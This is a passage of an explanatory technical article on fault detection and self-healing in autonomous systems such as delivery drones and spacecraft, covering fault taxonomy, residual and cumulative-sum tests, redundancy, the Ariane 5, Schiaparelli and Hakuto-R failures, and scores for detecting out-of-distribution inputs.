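# Self-Awareness and Self-Healing in Autonomous Systems: Tolerating Faults and Inputs Unlike the Training Data

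## What self-awareness and self-healing mean in a machine

An autonomous system, such as a robotaxi or space probe, is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do next and does it without a person steering from moment to moment. Engineers call such a machine self-healing if it can detect that it has lost some function, choose a response and return to acceptable service without outside repair. This requires self-awareness, which here means a running estimate of the machine's own condition and of what it can currently do well. It doesn't imply consciousness, and even a battery gauge that feeds the route planner is a small part of this self-awareness.

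One example of an autonomous system is a delivery drone with six rotors, two cameras, a satellite positioning receiver and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Most of its software is ordinary code, but two components are learned, meaning that engineers fitted their behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. An obstacle detector marks branches, cables and walls in the camera images, and a motion model predicts how the drone will move after a given set of motor commands. Machine learning researchers tend to measure how far a single model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use a similar drone in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* to argue against this habit, because the people underneath the drone care whether the whole machine stays safe.

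### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

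On the drone, a cracked solder joint inside the inertial sensor is a fault. While the two halves of the joint still touch, the fault is dormant and has no effect. When vibration opens the crack, the sensor reports the wrong rate of rotation and the flight software computes the wrong tilt, which is an error. If the drone then swerves off its path, it has failed. An error doesn't always lead to failure, because the software may overwrite the bad value before using it, or a second source of information may correct it. Most of the opportunity for self-healing comes after an error occurs but before it causes a failure.

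The chain also repeats at every boundary inside the machine. If we treat the inertial sensor as a system, it fails as soon as it delivers a wrong reading. For the flight software that receives the reading, this failure is an external fault that starts a new chain. Whether an event is a fault or a failure therefore depends on which part of the machine we treat as the system.

A system can also fail when every part meets its specification, because the specification is incomplete. Nobody can fully specify what counts as an obstacle, so training images serve as the specification for a learned detector. If the detector misses a type of crane that was absent from those images, a technician would find nothing broken in it. Under the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the omission is still a fault that people introduced during development.

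### Spacecraft, then server rooms

Space engineers had to deal with this early, since no mechanic can reach a probe and a radio signal may take hours to arrive. For the two Voyager probes, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote fault-protection programs that looked for problems and acted on them. Voyager 2 needed them soon after its launch on August 20, 1977. According to *Voyager, the space triumph that nearly wasn't* (2014), a Los Angeles Times article, the spacecraft was tumbling and its computer began switching from primary systems to backups. Some engineers wanted to reboot the computer. One of them realised that a reset would be fatal, because the sun sensor still had to lock onto the Sun before the craft could orient itself. They waited, and Voyager 2 steadied. Even trained engineers could not easily tell whether the machine's unusual behaviour was a fault or its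 response to one.

The practice that grew out of such missions was fairly modest in its aims. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) sets the main goal, outside critical periods, as a safe state in which the spacecraft can still receive commands and which it can hold for typically two weeks. The general response, "safing", cancels the stored command sequence and cuts power to equipment the craft can do without. On-board software takes on a fault only if controllers on Earth cannot practically respond, or if the fault needs action within those two weeks. Diagnosis stays with people on the ground, and so does the return to normal operation where that is necessary. (Critical events reverse the priorities. During an orbit insertion, finishing the manoeuvre ranks above the safety of the craft, since a craft that safely misses the planet has lost its mission anyway.)

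Two of JPL's simplifying assumptions matter for any machine with learned parts. The first, part of the minimum requirement, is that no second fault occurs until the response to the first has finished. The second is that fault protection usually does not have to cover errors in the design of the hardware or software. This is sensible for a carefully reviewed probe running conventional code. It fits the drone badly, because a gap in the training data of its obstacle detector is a design error, and every copy of the detector has it.

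The word "self-healing" gained currency through work at IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed a remedy for software complexity called "autonomic computing", after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate without conscious attention. That October, IBM released a manifesto warning of a software complexity crisis, in which systems with tens of millions of lines of code needed skilled staff to install, tune and maintain them. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the programme, which included self-healing, self-configuration, self-optimisation and self-protection. In that paper, self-healing meant that a system would detect, diagnose and repair localised problems caused by bugs or by failures of hardware and software.

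Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. Only then does a diagnostic program search the log files, using a map of which modules depend on which, to infer which of the three caused the fault. It sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module. Kephart and Chess were describing a vision that they expected to take many years to achieve. Automation would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and only later act alone.

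### The loop

What has lasted best from the IBM programme is a diagram. An "autonomic manager" sits beside the thing it manages and cycles through four steps, monitor, analyse, plan and execute, all of which read from and write to a shared store of knowledge. Engineers abbreviate it as MAPE-K. Suppose that one of the drone's motors has worn and produces less thrust than it should:

1. Monitoring collects motor speeds and currents, the drone's tilt and its position.
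2. Analysis compares these measurements with what a model of a healthy drone predicts. The difference between a measured and a predicted value is a residual, and here a pattern of residuals points to weak thrust at rotor four.
3. Planning picks a response, perhaps a lower speed limit and a landing site closer than the customer's garden.
4. Execution turns the plan into commands.

The shared knowledge includes the model of the healthy drone, the map of which functions depend on which parts, and the flight limits. It has to change along with the machine. If the planner shifts load away from rotor four and nobody updates the model, every later pass compares the rebalanced drone with the original one and raises the same alarm. JPL had met a version of this problem, and under its practice monitors should tolerate unusual readings after a fault response has reconfigured the craft, for instance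 by relaxing their thresholds.

Planning a vehicle's actions takes more than a list of its broken parts. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) reviews what researchers have meant by a self-aware vehicle. It quotes a NASA definition that requires awareness of the craft's internal state, awareness of its environment, and an assessment of its capabilities, both now and projected forward. The assessment of capabilities goes beyond older diagnostic systems, which return a yes or no for each component. One way to make this assessment is with a graph in which each node is a capability with a quality score and the links show what depends on what. For example, landing on a marked pad depends on locating the pad, which depends on the cameras and the light. Dirt on one lens lowers the score of every capability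 that relies on that camera, but by less if something else can supply the same information.

A system's capabilities can only be judged relative to the conditions it operates in. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions under which its designers intend it to work; for the drone, these might be daylight, no icing and wind below a set speed. Designers normally fix this domain in a document before the first flight. Colwell and colleagues, whose proposal Nolte and colleagues discuss, let it shrink during operation. Health monitors report to a manager, which works out a restricted domain for the machine's present state, and another monitor checks whether the machine is still operating within it. With one camera dead, the drone might no longer be allowed to fly at dusk but could still make deliveries at noon. Nolte and colleagues want vehicles to have this sort of tactical adjustment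 and possibly a separate fallback layer too, because tactical decisions can take seconds and some errors need a faster response.

### When the data change

An operational design domain lists conditions that people thought to name. A learned component also has an unwritten boundary, set by its training data.

Here x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct output, such as "cable ahead". The training examples are pairs (x, y) drawn from a joint distribution p(x, y). Distribution shift means that the pairs encountered in operation come from a different distribution. Since p(x, y) = p(x)p(y | x) = p(y)p(x | y), a shift can be described by which factor has changed. The examples below follow Sinha and colleagues.

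| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | A vision model trained on daytime images flies at night |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | possibly p(x) | Ageing motors produce less thrust for the same command |

(Sinha and colleagues use "concept shift" more loosely than the table does, for fundamental changes in whatever process generates the data.)

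The categories can overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain grey streak is ten times as common in images with a cable as in images without one. In a district where one image in a hundred contains a cable, about 9% of images with the streak contain a cable. If the drone moves to a district where one image in ten contains a cable, that share rises to about 53%. This is label shift, because cables look the same and only their frequency has changed, but it also changes p(y given x).

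Under covariate shift, the detector does worse at night even though the relation between image and correct answer is the same as by day. This happens because the detector only approximates that relation. Training made the approximation good where examples were plentiful but did little to constrain it elsewhere, including on night images.

This suggests a second way of looking at the problem, which Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty: determining which inputs a particular model can predict reliably, rather than comparing two distributions. Even when the distribution has not shifted, a model can be wrong on a rare input that its finite training set barely covered. Competence also depends on what the predictions are for. For a drone, missing an unfamiliar bird far away matters less than missing a nearby tree. Comparing distributions suits decisions about averages, such as whether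 to open service in a new city. Self-awareness relies more on the functional view, because a drone in flight has to assess its predictions for the image it has just taken.

Researchers usually call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), though Sinha and colleagues point out that the term has no generally accepted precise definition. Flight makes it even harder to define. Engineers typically train a detector on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but any one trip has one kind of weather, so the detector's mistakes in fog tend to come in long runs. A drone's own behavior can also make its inputs differ from the training data. If engineers collected their data with slow, cautious flying and the drone then flies aggressively, other aircraft may react in ways its prediction models never covered.

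### A fault in one part is a shift for another

In steady hover, each of the drone's six rotors carries about a sixth of the weight. If the worn motor makes one rotor deliver 10% less thrust than commanded, total lift falls by a sixtieth, or roughly 1.7%, and the drone also starts to tilt because the loss is all on one side. The motion model receives the same commands as before the fault and still predicts level flight, which is no longer correct. The mechanical fault has changed p(y given x), the relation between command and motion, so it is a concept shift for the model, even though the software is unchanged and has no defect. Sinha and colleagues warn that slowly degrading actuators can make such a model's predictions dangerously inaccurate.

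A check on the inputs alone would miss this, at least to begin with, since every command looks ordinary. Sinha and colleagues note that methods for judging a model's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs generally apply only to covariate shift. To catch the worn motor, some process has to compare predictions with what the drone then did. (The separation does not last. Once the controller starts asking more of the weak rotor, the commands drift away from the training data as well.)

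A smeared lens is the opposite case. The correct answer for a branch in front of the drone is still "obstacle", but the image is blurred in a way that the training images were not. This is close to a covariate shift, and a monitor on the inputs has a fair chance of catching it. In the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues, the camera has failed and its failure reaches the detector as an external fault, while machine learning researchers would say that the detector is receiving OOD inputs. The terms differ because the two research communities grew up separately.

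Data can also shift without a fault, as it does at nightfall. Faults and shifts need different remedies. A second camera helps when the first is smeared but not in darkness, which affects both. It also doesn't help if both cameras feed copies of a detector whose training data included no tower cranes. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical redundant channels protect against hardware faults because hardware tends to fail independently, while a reproducible design fault calls for channels that people designed separately. During flight, telling a fault from a data shift is itself a diagnostic problem.

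### Robustness and self-healing

There are two broad ways to get through any of this. A robust system performs acceptably under the disturbance without changing its behaviour. A self-healing system detects the disturbance and changes what it does. A detector that works at dusk because its training set included dusk is robust. A drone that registers the detector's growing unreliability, slows down and relies more on its other sensors is healing itself, provided that the slower flight still counts as acceptable service. (Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which leaves open how a system achieves it.)

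*Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, a survey by Paudel (2022), draws a similar distinction by sorting methods according to when engineers apply them. Offline methods are used before deployment. Domain randomisation, for instance, trains a robot in so many varied environments that the real one should look like another variation. Online methods are used while the robot is in service, either to monitor it for signs of trouble or to choose the model that best suits its present surroundings. These categories match robustness and self-healing only approximately, because an online method may detect a problem without correcting it. In one of Paudel's examples, a human takes over the driving wherever the robot has a poor record of detecting pedestrians.

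A drone probably needs both robustness and self-healing, because each has limits. Robustness holds only within some range of conditions. Some researchers train models for the worst case within a chosen range of shifts, but, as Sinha and colleagues observe, it is often unclear how large that range should be, and a novel fault may fall outside any range the engineers choose. Self-healing can in principle handle more, because it responds to what has actually happened, but it takes time. At high speed, one missed detection in one image can make a collision unavoidable. Until the drone has detected the problem and its response has taken effect, it has only its robustness to protect it.

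Robustness can also conceal damage. A good controller may compensate for the weak rotor so smoothly that the parcels keep arriving on time and nobody checks the motor until a second one fails. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking faults this way can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of spare capacity, and note that practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection. So a monitor is useful even while the drone can still compensate for the fault.

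The self-healing mechanism can itself be faulty. It can raise a false alarm, so JPL requires that entering a fault response by mistake must not endanger the spacecraft, although during critical events this is only a goal. It can also fail to act when needed. JPL reports numerous cases in which supposedly redundant systems did not switch to the backup after the primary path stopped working, and it holds that a systematic search through the possible failure modes could have revealed the problem in time to redesign.

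## Detecting failed sensors, actuators and software

A monitor is a process that watches a machine while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It has no direct access to a cracked solder joint or a worn bearing, only to signals. Engineers therefore list the faults they expect and work out what trace each one would leave in the signals available on board. For the delivery drone, part of such a list might look like this:

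| Fault | Evidence on board | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Flight software hangs | Regular messages stop | Watchdog timer |
| Camera freezes | Successive images are identical | Comparison with the last image |
| Inertial sensor sticks at one value | The reading loses its usual noise | Lower limit on variation |
| Inertial sensor exceeds its range | The reading sits at the maximum | Range check |
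| Satellite position jumps | The drone appears to move faster than it can fly | Residual test |
| Rotor wears | The drone repeatedly rises less than commanded | Cumulative sum of residuals |
| Software computes a wrong tilt | Tilt disagrees with the camera's horizon | Comparison of independent sources |

A healthy inertial sensor always shows a little noise, even in a steady hover, so a perfectly constant reading is counterintuitively a worse sign than a jittery one. The list omits any fault that nobody thought of, and the system may have no monitor for it.

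### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that runs independently of the main program. The flight software has to reset it at regular intervals. If the counter runs out before it is reset, the watchdog restarts the computer or hands control to a spare. For example, if the drone's control loop runs 100 times a second and the watchdog allows 50 milliseconds, five missed cycles in a row trigger it.

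A watchdog timer, which software must reset regularly, detects software that has stopped, but it misses a program that computes the wrong tilt and still resets the timer on time. It can also miss a frozen control loop if programmers put the reset instruction in a routine that the hardware runs automatically, because that routine can keep resetting the timer. A common remedy is to reset the timer only if every important task has reported since the last reset.

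Restarting is also a poor response for a machine that needs continuous control. If the drone's computer takes two seconds to reboot and the rotors stop meanwhile, the drone falls about 20 metres.

### Residuals and their expected spread

To detect wrong values, a monitor must compare them with something, usually a model's prediction. It then tests the difference, called the residual. Whether a residual of one metre indicates a fault depends on how accurate the sensor and the model are. The Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating position and motion from noisy sensors, helps because it computes how large the residual should be.

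Take the drone's altitude, with invented numbers. The filter works in a cycle:

1. It predicts the present altitude from the last estimate and the motor commands. Say the prediction is 50.0 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and therefore a variance P of 0.09.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the new satellite reading to get the residual r. The reading has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and a variance R of 0.16.
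3. It adds the variances to get the expected variance of the residual, V = P + R = 0.25. The expected standard deviation is thus 0.5 metres.
4. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading, by the fraction K = P/V = 0.36.

A reading of 51.0 metres is two standard deviations from the prediction, and a gap at least that large happens by chance about one time in 22. The filter accepts the reading and moves the estimate to 50.36 metres. A reading of 52.5 metres is five standard deviations away. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap that large occurs less than once in a million readings, so the monitor can raise an alarm and the filter can discard the reading. When several measurements arrive together, r becomes a vector and V a matrix, and the monitor tests the number d² = rᵀV⁻¹r. For a position in three dimensions, d² exceeds 21.1 with a probability of 0.0001 in a healthy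 system.

The test depends on V, which in turn depends on noise figures that engineers supplied. Ordinary gusts set off alarms if those figures are too small, and the test treats faults as noise if they are too large.

The test can miss a slow drift even when the figures are right. Suppose that the drone hovers, its satellite altitude drifts upwards by one centimetre per reading, and the filter has no other source of altitude. Because the estimate moves 36% of the way to each reading, it follows the drift, and the residual settles at 1/0.36, or about 2.8 centimetres, far below the expected 50. After 1,000 readings the estimate is wrong by almost ten metres, although no single residual has looked unusual. To detect the drift, the monitor needs an independent reference, such as the change in the apparent size of objects in the camera images.

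### Adding up small deviations

A worn rotor produces residuals that are individually unremarkable but lean the same way. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

Here r(t) is the residual at time t divided by its expected standard deviation, with its sign chosen so that the suspected fault makes it positive. The allowance k is subtracted at every step. Without the maximum with zero, the sum could fall far below zero during a long healthy period, which would delay detection of a later fault.

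Suppose k = 0.5 and the healthy drone's residuals are 0.2, −0.9 and 1.1. S goes to 0, 0 and 0.6. The rotor then wears, and the next residuals are 1.4, 0.3 and 2.0, which take S to 1.5, 1.3 and 2.8. None of these residuals exceeds a limit of three standard deviations, but S is already more than halfway to an alarm at h = 5. Healthy residuals average zero, so they lower S by an average of 0.5 per step until it reaches 0. A shift of one standard deviation raises S by an average of 0.5 per step, so S takes about ten steps to climb from 0 to 5.

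The exact average is 10.4 samples, according to a table from JMP, a maker of statistics software. The same table covers the older method of testing each sample alone against a limit of three standard deviations, which takes 44 samples to catch that shift. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the averages are 38 samples for the cumulative sum and 155 for the single-sample test. The cumulative sum is no more prone to false alarms either, with one every 465 samples against one every 370. (These figures are for charts that watch for shifts in both directions. One sum watching one direction gives half as many false alarms, about one every 930 samples.)

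A factory that takes one sample an hour can tolerate this rate of false alarms, but the drone takes ten samples a second and would have one every minute and a half. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, and a standard approximation estimates both effects. For k = 0.5, let b = h + 1.166. The average number of samples between false alarms is about 2(eᵇ − b − 1), and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation is about 2(b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ) samples.

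| h | Samples between false alarms | Time between them at ten samples a second | Samples to catch a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 12 seconds | 6.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 93 seconds | 10.4 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 3.9 hours | 20.3 |
| 15 | 21 million | 580 hours | 30.3 |

(For h = 3, R Documentation's *xcusum.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, gives a published value of 117.59 from 1972.)

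The detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising h from 5 to 15 adds two seconds to the delay and reduces false alarms by a factor of more than 20,000. Two seconds hardly matters for a rotor that wears out over weeks. When a rotor has just lost a blade, the sum rises much faster. A shift of five standard deviations adds 4.5 per step, so the sum passes 15 on the fourth sample.

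These numbers are averages, and individual waits vary widely. SigmaXL, another software maker, gives an example in which false alarms come every 370 samples on average but the median wait is only 255. The calculation also assumes that successive residuals are independent and follow a normal distribution. At ten samples a second they probably aren't independent, because a three-second gust pushes thirty residuals the same way, and the real false-alarm rate can be much higher than the one in the table. The test doesn't help detect the drifting satellite receiver either. The receiver's residuals shift by only 0.056 standard deviations, well below the allowance k, so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

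Engineers sometimes start S at h/2 instead of zero when a fault is more likely than usual, such as after a repair or restart. This shortens the detection delay if the fault is still there, but it also shortens the interval between false alarms, from 168 samples to 149 in one two-sided example on the manual page with h = 4.

### How many alarms are false

A monitor that makes ten checks a second, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.0001, makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises an average of 3.6 false alarms. If real faults occur once in 1,000 hours, only about one alarm in 3,600 is real, even if the monitor never misses a fault. A drone that landed at every alarm would make an average of 1.2 unnecessary landings during a 20-minute delivery.

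A monitor with an error rate of one in 10,000 still raises far more false alarms than there are real faults, because it checks often and the drone rarely breaks. To get down to one false alarm per real fault, each check would need a false-alarm probability of about 0.00000003. With normally distributed residuals, this means raising the limit from 3.9 standard deviations to about 5.5. A fault that shifts the residual by four standard deviations would then trip a given check about 6% of the time, down from 54%. The false-alarm rate at the higher limit is also hard to verify, because few engineers have enough healthy flight data to know how often a residual exceeds 5.5 standard deviations, and gusts and bumps tend to produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts.

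Another option is to wait for several failed checks in a row. If the checks were independent, the probability of three failing by chance would be 0.0001³, or one in a trillion, and waiting for them would add only 0.2 seconds. But the same gust affects checks that close together, so the real improvement is smaller and has to be measured. The drone can also respond to each alarm by slowing down briefly, which is acceptable a few times an hour, and land only if the alarm persists.

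### Voting among redundant units

When no good model exists, a monitor can check a sensor by comparing it with redundant measurements. *Self-Healing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratasich, 2019) uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of missing redundancy. An automatic system meant to prevent stalls acted on faulty input. Boeing had given it only one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, mounted outside the aircraft and exposed to ice and birds.

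If two altimeters read 50 metres and 12 metres, a monitor can detect a fault but cannot identify which altimeter is wrong. A third reading of 49 metres shows that the 12-metre reading is wrong, if only one altimeter has failed. A common voting rule takes the median, here 49 metres, so that one extreme reading does not skew the result as it would an average.

The appeal of redundancy comes from multiplication. If each of two units fails with a probability of 0.0001 in an hour, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001. Voting among three such units is slightly worse than this, at about 0.00000003, because any two faulty units can outvote the healthy one and there are three possible pairs. (The pair's better figure assumes that a failed unit announces its failure, for example by going silent.)

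Independence is a strong assumption, because units from the same batch may share a manufacturing defect, and units in the same box share heat, vibration and a power supply. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts. Suppose that 5% of each unit's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The probability of losing both in the same hour is then about 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, which is 500 times the figure for independent units. A third unit of the same type would hardly help if the shared cause disables it too, but halving the fraction of failures with a shared cause would halve the risk.

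Different kinds of sensor share fewer causes of failure, and a drone already carries several that measure related things. Its speed can be estimated from the satellite receiver, from accelerations added up over time, and from the movement of the ground in camera images. Ratasich proposes storing such relations in a knowledge base and automatically generating monitors from it. The monitors compare related signals, allowing for uncertainty in their values and also in their timing, because readings from different devices arrive late and at different rates. When a sensor fails, the system searches the same knowledge base for a combination of other sensors to replace it.

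### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on June 4, 1996, is the standard example of common-cause failure in software. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck et al., 1996), the report of the official inquiry, reconstructs it almost step by step. The rocket measured its orientation and movement with two inertial units that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup.

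Both units ran a routine that aligned them before lift-off. The routine served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because the older Ariane 4 had needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown. Part of the routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the number exceeded the limit in the backup unit.

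The unit's software detected the problem and, as specified, reported a failure and shut the processor down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket reached an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow and began to break up.

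The error was detected here, but the response was based on the false assumption that an error inside a unit means a random hardware fault and that the backup will therefore be healthy. Lions and colleagues write that the rule switched off two critical units that were still healthy. A third copy would have shut down as well. Restarting was no use either, because a unit that has shut down in flight cannot easily work out its orientation again.

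The programmers had considered this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but there is no evidence that anyone checked this against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. The failure closely resembles distribution shift, although the program had no learned component. The code had worked over the range of inputs that Ariane 4 produced, and Ariane 5 produced values outside it. According to the inquiry, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the failure.

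Lions and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. They also want engineers to presume software faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct. This is stricter than JPL's guidance from a year earlier, which usually did not require on-board fault protection to cover design errors.

### When a sensor and an estimate disagree

The main computer on Ariane 5 lost its source of data. Two later landers crashed even though their altimeters worked, because their software resolved conflicting data in favour of a wrong estimate.

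The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a test lander, Schiaparelli, to Mars. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a shortened version of the inquiry report, describes its descent on October 19, 2016. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its maximum, and while the flag stayed up, the navigation software calculated the lander's orientation as if the lander were rotating steadily at the maximum rate. The lander was actually swinging back and forth, so the estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

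The engineers had expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds. Lakdawalla (2016), in *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE*, quotes an ESA statement that the saturation lasted about one second. At the rate implied by those figures, 15 milliseconds would have added only two or three degrees of error. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded.

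The radar altimeter came on later and worked properly. It measured distance along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied this by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of four kilometres would become an altitude of minus 3.9 kilometres. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial estimate failed for more than five seconds. The software was programmed to then use the radar anyway, because landing was impossible without it. This was reasonable in itself, but the software did not check the orientation estimate that turned a correct distance into a negative altitude.

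Because the estimated altitude was below ground level, the software released the parachute and soon switched off the thrusters. They had fired for three seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at 540 kilometres an hour.

The inquiry found no sign of a malfunction in the inertial sensor. The fast swinging was a natural effect that the project's parachute model had left out, although simulations before the flight had shown rates above 150 degrees a second. Most of the checks that Tolker-Nielsen recommends are very simple. For example, altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not upside down, since an upside-down lander would not have received them from the ground.

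The first Hakuto-R lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, reached the Moon in April 2023. Its software compared each altimeter reading with its own estimate and rejected any that differed too much, as a Kalman filter can discard a residual of five standard deviations. ispace (2023) reports that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a crater rim with a cliff about three kilometres high. The reading was correct (Mehta, *Moon Monday #129*), but the software classified it as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. When the lander's estimated altitude reached zero, it had slowed to less than one metre a second but was still about five kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then presumably fell.

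The company had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke. It had also changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The altimeter's reading at the cliff was, again, a correct input from outside the conditions that engineers had tested.

Once a filter starts rejecting a sensor's readings, the estimate no longer receives the information that could correct it. One safeguard is to keep examining the rejected readings. A single stray value is probably noise, but a long run of rejected values that are consistent with each other may mean that the estimate is wrong. A stuck sensor also gives consistent readings, so the monitor should check whether the readings change as the known motion predicts. Over the fairly level ground beyond the cliff, Hakuto-R's altimeter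 should have shown the altitude falling at about the expected speed, but offset by about three kilometres.

Software should not always trust the altimeter. The company's second lander crashed in June 2025, and this time ispace (2025) traces the crash to the laser rangefinder's hardware. Valid measurements arrived too late for the lander to slow down enough. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company insists the two crashes were only superficially alike and that its software fixes had worked. Both accounts rest on the company's own analysis of its flight data. A disagreement between sources shows that something is wrong, but identifying the faulty source requires a separate diagnosis.

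### Learned fault detectors

All of these tests rely on somebody writing down what normal behaviour looks like. A learned fault detector gets this from recorded data instead. It can be trained as a classifier on recordings that people have labelled "healthy" or with a fault such as "worn bearing", or it can be trained only on healthy flights. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor signals into a few numbers and then reconstructs the signals from them. After training on healthy flights, it reconstructs healthy signals well, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault. Engineers can treat this error as a residual and apply a threshold or a cumulative sum to it.

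Such a network can learn relations that nobody would think to write as an equation, such as how a failing bearing changes the vibration at several motor speeds. But classifiers need examples of faults, and these are scarce. At one fault per 1,000 hours, a fleet that flies 10,000 hours records about ten faults across all types. Developers usually add simulated or deliberately induced faults, but whatever the simulator leaves out is then missing from the detector too, just as the gap in Schiaparelli's parachute model carried over into the lander's design.

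Reported accuracy can be misleading because test sets often contain far more faults than ordinary operation does. A detector that classifies 99% of healthy one-second recordings correctly would still raise 36 false alarms an hour in flight, ten times as many as the monitor in the earlier calculation. Reported accuracy may also be too high if developers cut one flight into short recordings and put some in the training set and others in the test set, because the detector can then recognise the flight instead of the fault. Testing on flights, and preferably aircraft, that were not used in training is fairer.

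A detector trained on healthy flights also reacts to anything unusual, so it may mistake the first snowfall for a fault. Retraining it during service would reduce such alarms, and Ratasich regards continuous learning during operation as a key feature of self-healing. But as with the drifting satellite receiver, if the rotor wears slowly enough, the model adapts to each day's slightly weaker thrust and the residual stays small, so the detector can miss the fault. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and comparing the drone's behavior with both models' predictions, though the frozen copy will raise more alarms as the drone ages normally.

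## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The delivery drone's obstacle detector gives an answer for every image, even if the image shows a tower crane and the training set contained none. Residual tests are of little use here because they need a prediction of the next measurement, and nobody has a good model for predicting the next camera image. Instead, monitors for learned components usually compute a score that should be high when an input is unlike the training data, and they raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

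### Five ways to score an image

For simplicity, suppose the detector only has to sort each image into one of a few classes, such as branch, cable or wall. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers e(x), called features, and combines these into one number fₖ, called a logit, for each class k. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. Most scores reuse the features or logits, so engineers can add them to a trained network without retraining it.

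The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The simplest score is the largest pₖ, with a low value treated as suspicious. This relies on the network spreading probability across several classes when an image is unfamiliar. But a network trained only on branches, cables and walls has to divide all of the probability among those classes, and a crane's steel lattice may look so unlike a branch or a wall that nearly all the probability goes to "cable". The score also flags some familiar images, which can be ambiguous, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A branch lying across a cable might split the probability evenly and set off an alarm, even though the training set was full of such scenes.

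Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 9, 5 and 4 give a largest probability of 0.976, and so do logits of 3, −1 and −2. The energy score keeps this information:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The energy is −9.02 in the first case and −3.02 in the second. The second image is more suspicious because its higher energy means weaker evidence for every class. This score relies on unfamiliar objects producing weak evidence for every class, so it too fails to detect the crane if the lattice strongly activates the features that the network uses to recognise cables.

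The Mahalanobis score works with the features. For each class, engineers compute the mean μₖ of the training images' features, and they estimate a covariance matrix C that describes how features spread around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class, in units of that spread:

d²(x) = minₖ (e(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − μₖ)

This is the same quantity as in the Kalman filter's residual test, applied to features instead of sensor readings. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.1, a deviation of 2.0 in the first gives d² = 4, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second gives d² = 25. The score assumes that the features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class.

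Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about shape. They store the features of the training images and take the average distance from the new image to the k closest ones:

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖e(x) − e(xᵢ)‖

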